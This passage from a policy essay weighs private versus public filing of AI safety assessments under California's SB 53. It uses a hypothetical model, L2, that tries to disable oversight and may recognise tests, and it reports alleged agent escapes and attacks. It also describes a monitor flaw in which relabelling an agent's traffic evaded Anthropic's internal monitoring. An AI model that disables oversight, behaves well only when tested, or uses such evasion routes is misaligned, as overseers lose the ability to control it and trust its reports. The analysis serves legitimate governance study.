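Testing the safeguards directly gives stronger evidence. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent about three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor agents inside the company. The researcher found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic fixed some of them. If someone did the same at Larkfield, officials would no longer depend on Larkfield's own count of missed attempts.

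Outside evaluation depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic invited METR, agreed what METR's staff would see, and could decline next time. The four organisations whose staff will work inside OpenAI also depend on the access it gives them. SB 53 does not require a company to use outside evaluators or to send their reports to Cal OES.

According to committee staff at the California State Assembly, the audits that legislators dropped from the bill would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Such an audit could have shown whether Larkfield carried out the assessments it had promised, but not whether those assessments were any good.

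### Comparing a filing with public documents

Officials could also compare a summary with what the company tells the public. If Larkfield's public report on L2 called attempts to disable oversight "rare" and its summary four weeks later gave a rate of 60 in 400, Cal OES would have an obvious reason to ask about the discrepancy.

Outsiders have already used public documents to question whether a company followed its safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before release. OpenAI disagreed, arguing that its framework required those safeguards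 only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

The disagreement was largely about how to read the framework, which was public. If a summary sent to Cal OES had raised the same issue, only the few officials allowed to read it could have noticed, and they have no duty to check.

Even a diligent official may miss an omission when comparing the filing with the public report. Larkfield writes both, so if it left the same fact out of each, the official would find no contradiction. If the company never releases a model, there may be no public report to compare.

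The authority might also compare filings with incident reports, but the state considered even the attack on Hugging Face to be below the reporting threshold. Lawyers at LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thought the attack might meet some of the criteria in the category for models that deceive their developers, but found it far less clear that it met all of them. Mission Local reported that OpenAI and a group of outside investigators made the details public instead.

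### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta's suit is the best available evidence of how much a developer may know that the authorities do not, though its claims remain allegations.

According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

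Other counts vary widely. OpenAI had publicly described six instances of "unexpected or concerning behavior" by the time Mother Jones wrote about them in September. Mother Jones also relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. These included behaviour that the companies elicit in their own safety tests, and the report's sources knew of no tangible harm. A developer could truthfully report six, 80 or tens of thousands in a quarterly summary, depending on what it counts, so Cal OES would need the developer's definition as well as the number.

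California also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped from their test environment. If staff missed the signs, a summary written that month could have been honest and still omitted the escape, but if they saw and ignored them, a reassuring summary might have been misleading. The complaint leaves both possibilities open, and telling which happened would require internal records.

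OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If so, Cal OES could have read every summary carefully and still not known about the attack while it was happening.

Bonta had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). When he sued about seven weeks later, he alleged that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public material and had refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. If that is true, even a subpoena did not give the state complete information. But the state says the figure of more than 80 came from OpenAI, so asking a company directly can still reveal new information.

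The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the opening paragraphs, which set out the state's case, mention neither SB 53 nor any filing with Cal OES. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute.

Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary of the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, so the state would have to show that the company made a similar promise there. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading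 the public about its safeguards, but under SB 53 it would have to connect those statements to catastrophic risk or to that framework. Bonta may have found the older laws easier to use.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

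### Who reads the filings

Cal OES needs staff who can evaluate the summaries, even when they are truthful and detailed. SB 53 did not appropriate any money, so the agency has to pay for this work from its general budget or later funding. It has not published how many people read the summaries, what they cost to handle, or whether any of those readers has evaluated an AI model.

Cal OES has long experience of earthquakes, wildfires and cyberattacks, and a homeland security division. That background would help if a summary warned of an attack on water systems, but it would not help much in deciding whether 400 tasks are enough to test for rare behaviour. The agency could recruit specialists, though it would be competing for them with companies that pay far more.

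The Attorney General can assign more lawyers, and the complaint against OpenAI lists eight besides Bonta. They could find contradictions between documents but would need technical experts to judge a test.

The AI Office is better equipped. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, though many of them work on research funding, innovation policy or other parts of the AI Act. It also invited bids that year for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating models, with separate contracts for areas such as loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The Office can also call on the scientific panel.

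The office's workload is much heavier too. The documents that developers publish with their most capable models can run to more than 200 pages, and a Model Report has to include material they leave out. If ten companies each filed two reports of that length a year, officials would have at least 4,000 pages to read, plus updates.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so it may be better able to judge a risk assessment than either authority. However, it sees only what developers agree to share.

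### Why an honest filer can be wrong

Even if Larkfield reports everything it knows and Cal OES has excellent staff, the figures for L2 could still give a false picture, partly because the samples are small. L2 tried to disable oversight in 11 of 400 tasks, or 2.75%, but the true rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4.9%, just below the 5% threshold. The monitor caught nine of the 11 attempts, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 98%. An official could work this out from the informative summary but not from the bare one, which has no numbers.

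A larger sample would not help if L2 behaves differently when it recognises a test. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as a file system with too few files or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. A model that notices these clues might behave well during the test and differently during ordinary work.

One way to measure whether a model can recognise tests is to show it a mixture of tests and real interactions and ask it to tell them apart. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given a random test and a random real interaction, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the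 time. This shows that models can often recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently because of it.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. This count misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

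Anthropic's researchers also examined the patterns of activity inside that model that are linked to recognising tests. When they weakened those patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. That is better evidence that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, but an outsider would need access to the model's internals to repeat the experiment.

For L2, the effect on the reported rate could be large. If L2 recognised half of the 400 tasks as tests and always behaved well in those, its 11 attempts would all come from the other 200 tasks, a rate of 5.5%, which is above Larkfield's 5% threshold. The rate would pass 5% if L2 recognised more than 45% of the tasks and behaved well in them. Larkfield at least mentions in its informative summary that L2 may recognise some tasks as tests, but without an estimate of how many, an official cannot tell whether L2 is above or below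 the threshold.

A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks a target is part of an exercise may attack it more readily than it would attack a real company. Larkfield could reasonably make that argument about an alarming result.

Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems, but only if someone or something reads them. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR staff have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on prompt instructions to restrain them. A developer that counts only what its monitor flags will leave out whatever the monitor misses. NPR reported that OpenAI has admitted that before the Hugging Face attack it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Bonta also cites a later OpenAI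 research report, which he describes as finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a preliminary assessment by Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Because of this, Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment. A developer in Anthropic's position could truthfully tell Cal OES that an outside evaluator had found no serious misalignment. If it left out Apollo's doubts and someone noticed, a court might have to decide whether the statement was misleading.

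## The case for private filing and the case for publication

If Larkfield published its summary of the August assessment, researchers who test models might spot a weak method that Cal OES had missed, but people trying to get past the company's monitor could read it too. Developers and researchers also argue for private filing on the grounds that publication would reveal trade secrets to rivals and that companies may write more frankly if only officials will read their assessments.

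### What attackers and competitors could learn

The security argument for private filing is strongest when a flaw has not been fixed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a weakness that METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it was no longer monitored. Even one sentence about this in a public filing, before the flaw was fixed, would have shown a malicious employee how to avoid monitoring.

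METR has nevertheless reported the flaw publicly. The danger of describing a weakness mostly ends when the company repairs it, so the security argument supports delay better than permanent secrecy. But SB 53's exemption for the summaries has no end date. In California's expert report, Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend disclosing specific vulnerabilities first to the people who can fix them. They say general details about risk can be public, especially if other models have already shown the same risk, and that computer security offers little support for relying on obscurity.

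In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish the methods that shape how a model behaves from the safeguards that catch it misbehaving. Publishing the methods will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but publishing the safeguards might. They also note that misaligned models could read what is published. If Larkfield put a description of L2's monitor on its website, the text could end up in L3's training data.

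The argument for secrecy depends on a filing containing something specific enough to exploit. Larkfield's informative summary contains such a detail in the line about the monitor's two misses, but its bare summary does not. The case for secrecy would be stronger if investigators traced a real attack to a published safety report. If developers published detailed reports for years and no such case emerged, the argument would look much weaker for everything except unrepaired flaws.

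Publication could also expose trade secrets. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out that rivals would learn something about a company's research strategy from the share of computing power it spends on its own models. This information could also push rivals to automate their own research faster, which would harm the public as well as the company and is therefore a better reason for secrecy than lost profit. The researchers suggest publishing rounded or relative figures, or delaying publication. Anthropic has already disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model, so companies can evidently tolerate releasing some information of this kind when they choose the figure and the timing.

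Developers generally favour publishing with the sensitive parts withheld. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which allows the company to redact or summarise published results to protect intellectual property or safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that openness about tests "can create information hazards in high-risk domains", according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). Neither position requires a filing to be entirely secret.

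### Whether companies write more frankly in private

Requiring companies to publish every bad result may discourage them from looking for bad results. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. METR has raised a similar worry about making companies publish how they govern internal use. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that, without legal protection, companies and even governments might suppress risk scenarios they had not yet found a way to prevent.

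This argument assumes that companies fear the public more than officials, but in California they have good reason to fear both. SB 53 gives a developer no immunity for what it admits in a summary, the Attorney General can sue, and an injured party's lawyers may obtain the document later. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore want to cut the line about the monitor's misses even if only six officials would read it.

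A company may fear publication partly because it would be the only one to publish. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, found that most did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, and that those that did gained little credit and might invite criticism. If every developer had to publish the same figures, readers could compare Larkfield's 11 attempts in 400 tasks with its rivals' results, and the number would look less like an admission of fault.

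Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also supplied nonpublic information for METR's Frontier Risk Report of 2026 and let METR publish the report without their approval. They volunteered, so their example is weak evidence of how a less willing company would behave. A better test would be for an auditor to compare the private and public versions of the same assessment. If the auditor found every unfavourable result from the private version in the public one, confidentiality would not have made the company more candid.

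American aviation has the longest experience with this trade-off. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. It handed the reports to NASA the following year because it expected people to report more freely to an agency with no power over their licences.

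Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details. The FAA will still record a violation it discovers by other means, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person

- reported the event to NASA within ten days;
- did not break the rule deliberately;
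- has had no violation in the previous five years.

Accidents and crimes fall outside this protection.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so people do respond to the offer. The effect on safety is harder to measure. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) relays the view that much of commercial aviation's progress came from shared incident databases. From February 2009 to January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But airlines also improved training and cockpit warning systems over the same decades, and NASA cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

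The comparison between aviation and AI fails in several ways. Aviation reports come mostly from individuals, who get immunity for their own honest mistakes, while SB 53's summaries come from companies. Giving a company immunity could weaken the case of the hospital that sued Larkfield. One pilot among thousands is hard to identify, but there are only a handful of AI developers, so anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had written a report. *From Incidents to Insights* also notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators.

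NASA removes the names from the aviation safety reports it receives and publishes much of their content in a database anyone can search. In California, by contrast, Cal OES knows which company wrote each summary, and the public sees none of it. The aviation record therefore supports giving authors limited immunity and having them report to a body that cannot punish them, but it offers little support for hiding the findings.

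European aviation law combines a duty to report with protection for those who report. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), its 2014 regulation provides for both compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes names and treats honest mistakes leniently. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on European and American experience to add that the operator, the regulator and the accident investigator should be separate bodies, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them. California has no independent investigator for AI.

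### Who else could correct a filing

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policy often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms. They accept that a carefully chosen audience, such as an agency or a certified auditor, is sometimes more appropriate. Their case is especially relevant to internal use, because a model used only inside a company does not generate the user complaints, press coverage and independent tests that a model on sale does, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

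Publication would make up for this only if outsiders could find errors by reading, and many of the best-documented discoveries came from people who had access to more than a written report. METR's researcher worked on Anthropic's own systems for three weeks. Government testers in the UK and the US found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards because the companies gave them access to versions the public did not have. An expert would find nothing to correct in Larkfield's bare summary, though the more informative summary would at least let her object that 400 tasks are too few. If outside readers of detailed public reports rarely found mistakes that reviewers with private access had missed, the case for publication would have to rest on accountability instead.

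Kolt and colleagues propose something between one official reader and everyone. They divide information into three categories and assign an audience to each.

| Category | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Upcoming training runs, data centre locations, biological data used in training | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers, independent experts |
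| Mitigations | Monitoring, security standards, occasions when procedures failed | Government, participating developers, independent experts |

Under the scheme, a developer would receive other developers' information only if it contributed its own. Companies could also share certain findings with only some government bodies, such as biological results with a biosecurity agency. Officials would always see the company's name, but rivals and experts would not see it on reports that could damage the company's reputation. Kolt and colleagues concede that these readers might still guess the company from the tests.

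Under this plan, the two misses by Larkfield's monitor would go to other developers and selected experts, while the size and method of L2's next training run would go only to officials. California sends the findings about risk to only one agency. Sharing these findings with rivals is useful because different companies' models often have the same weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that a technique for defeating one model's refusals can work on many others.

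The plan's weak point is cooperation between companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reported that fear of leaking intellectual property and uncertainty about competition law had already hindered developers from sharing test results with one another. The plan also gives hazardous findings to more people than a Californian filing does, so it relies on every recipient's security. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were based, which may help explain why the plan applies its strictest secrecy to commercially sensitive information rather than to the most dangerous information.

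Kolt and colleagues list four qualities that a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. Cal OES lacks the authority and has not shown the competence, while the AI Office has more of both. Filing privately with an office that lacks authority and competence protects the information but does not put it to use. The state could fix this without publishing the assessments, by hiring experts and giving them powers.

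Others have proposed similar tiers. The workshop's participants wanted developers to share the general insights of their risk models widely and keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends "targeted transparency" for internal use, in which companies show their tests and safeguards to selected staff and relevant government agencies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) separates information that government AI safety institutes should share with each other by default from information that needs a case-by-case decision or a high degree of trust. Each proposal requires someone to decide which tier a finding belongs to, and a developer deciding alone can put an embarrassing result in the most secret one.

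### Whether anyone can see the authority act

If Cal OES read Larkfield's alarming summary, which described 60 attempts to disable oversight, and did nothing, nobody outside would know that it had received a warning. If the agency instead telephoned Larkfield the same afternoon and persuaded it to stop the unattended agents, that would also stay hidden, and the agency would get no credit.

Bank supervision shows how officials can use good private information. US examiners can read a bank's internal risk reports, question its managers and inspect its books. They grade the bank and issue findings that it must address. The grades and findings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them without permission. The main justification is that news of a bad grade could start a run, in which customers withdraw their money and cause the failure they fear.

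Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and its supervisor, the Federal Reserve, published a review seven weeks later. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed its exposure to rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding on this until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's grade, but it failed before they finished. When it failed, it had 31 open findings of all kinds, about three times as many as similar banks. The reviewers concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's problems and had not pressed it hard enough to fix those they did find.

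Because the findings were secret, depositors and investors could not ask why the number was so high. But publication did not save the bank either, since readers of public information can miss a danger for months and then react all at once. The bank's public accounts for 2022 showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. Most depositors seem to have ignored this until 8 March, when the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. They withdrew $42 billion the next day.

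For AI, the argument about runs is much weaker. If Larkfield's customers left after reading about L2's monitor, the company would lose revenue, but L2 would not become more dangerous. Banks also report under agreed accounting rules, whereas developers choose their own tests, so published AI findings would be harder to compare. Bank examiners can demand documents and restrict a bank's business, but Cal OES cannot do either to a developer. If well-informed officials with strong powers were too slow in 2023, an agency with a two-page summary and no such powers is less likely to act in time. However, one failure can't establish how often confidential supervision works, because the public does not hear about the banks that examiners quietly rescue from their mistakes.

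The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also held data on a risk and acted on it only after an independent body published it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and has the right to publish its findings, counted 15,214 times in roughly the previous three years when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there. The FAA already had the data but had not acted on the pattern. Within weeks, the board published its count and recommended closing the helicopter route, and the FAA closed it.

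An authority may also be slow to act because it has grown close to the companies it oversees. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that in the years before Silicon Valley Bank failed, they had felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. The bank's chief executive sat on the board of the regional Federal Reserve bank that supervised it. Directors take no part in supervision, so his seat does not by itself prove that the bank was treated leniently, but depositors could reasonably have wondered whether it was.

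*From Principles to Rules* (2024) claims that regulators are less open to industry influence than the bodies that write technical standards. Even if that is true, industry may still have a good deal of influence over regulators. An office that depends on voluntary cooperation has a particular reason to stay quiet, because passing information on could damage its relations with industry, a risk that *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* lists. At Cal OES, incapacity is probably a greater danger than closeness to industry, because developers have little to gain from influencing an agency that cannot order them to do anything. Industry influence is a greater concern at the AI Office, because it meets signatories regularly and can fine them.

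Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest two safeguards for outside evaluators that would also suit officials. Evaluators could rotate between companies, and they could observe a waiting period before taking a job with a company they had assessed or one of its competitors. Nuclear and banking supervision already have similar rules. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer must learn a company's systems from the beginning, and few people have the expertise.

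Cal OES could make itself accountable without publishing the filings by announcing each year how many summaries it received, how many were late, how often it asked a follow-up question and how many it referred to the Attorney General. None of these numbers would help an attacker. Several years with no questions or referrals would suggest that nobody was reading the summaries closely, while regular follow-up would answer much of the objection to secrecy.

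### What a public version leaves out

Legislators and regulators have already written several compromises into the rules. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, and the public may receive a summary. California lets developers redact the documents they must publish, provided they describe what they removed, and Illinois will allow redactions in audit reports. California will also combine incidents from all companies in an annual report.

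The table applies these methods to Larkfield's August assessment, as if California allowed the company to use any of them.

| Public version | What it might contain | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted report | L2 tried to disable oversight in 11 of 400 tasks; the monitor's results are blacked out on security grounds | Whether the monitor works |
| Summary | Attempts stayed below Larkfield's threshold, and safeguards are in place | The rates, the number of tasks and the doubt about whether L2 recognised the tests |
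| Annual total | Developers filed 24 summaries, of which three described attempts to evade control | Which company and model, and how serious each case was |
| Statement that a review took place | An outside firm tested L2 in August | Every finding |

Redaction preserves the most, but the developer chooses what to remove and has an interest in the result. Larkfield could honestly black out the monitor's misses as a security risk, and a reader could not tell whether it would have published a perfect score. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years, which lets investigators check later. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe limits that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed for redacting reports by embedded evaluators. The company could remove information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third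 party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would also have the evaluator say whether the missing passages matter to the conclusions, so a reader of Larkfield's report would learn that the blacked-out lines were important without learning what they said.

Summaries give an assessment's conclusions without the evidence behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a standard public summary that states which risks the auditor examined, what the auditor concluded and with how much certainty, and what the company refused to show. The full report should contain enough detail for another auditor to repeat the key steps. A standard form would make omissions easier to notice, because readers would see if a company had dropped the section on exclusions.

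Totals work best when many companies report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that categories have to be broad enough for several reports to fall into each, or readers can work out who wrote them. California has only a few large developers, so the state would have to use categories so broad that readers learned almost nothing from them, or accept that rivals could identify the company behind a report. This problem rarely arises in aviation, where there are thousands of airliners.

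A bare statement that a review took place can be worse than silence if customers take it as a sign of approval. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The team led by Charnock and Mehta Moreno proposes a smaller step that fits the present law: since large developers already write quarterly summaries for California, they could publish redacted copies. They would start with four questions about a company's internal models:

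- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it will do if it sees them;
- how the models' abilities differ from those of the models on sale;
- which safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

SB 53 does not appear to prohibit a developer from publishing its own summary, since the secrecy rules restrict officials. Larkfield could post its informative version now, with the line about the monitor's two misses removed.
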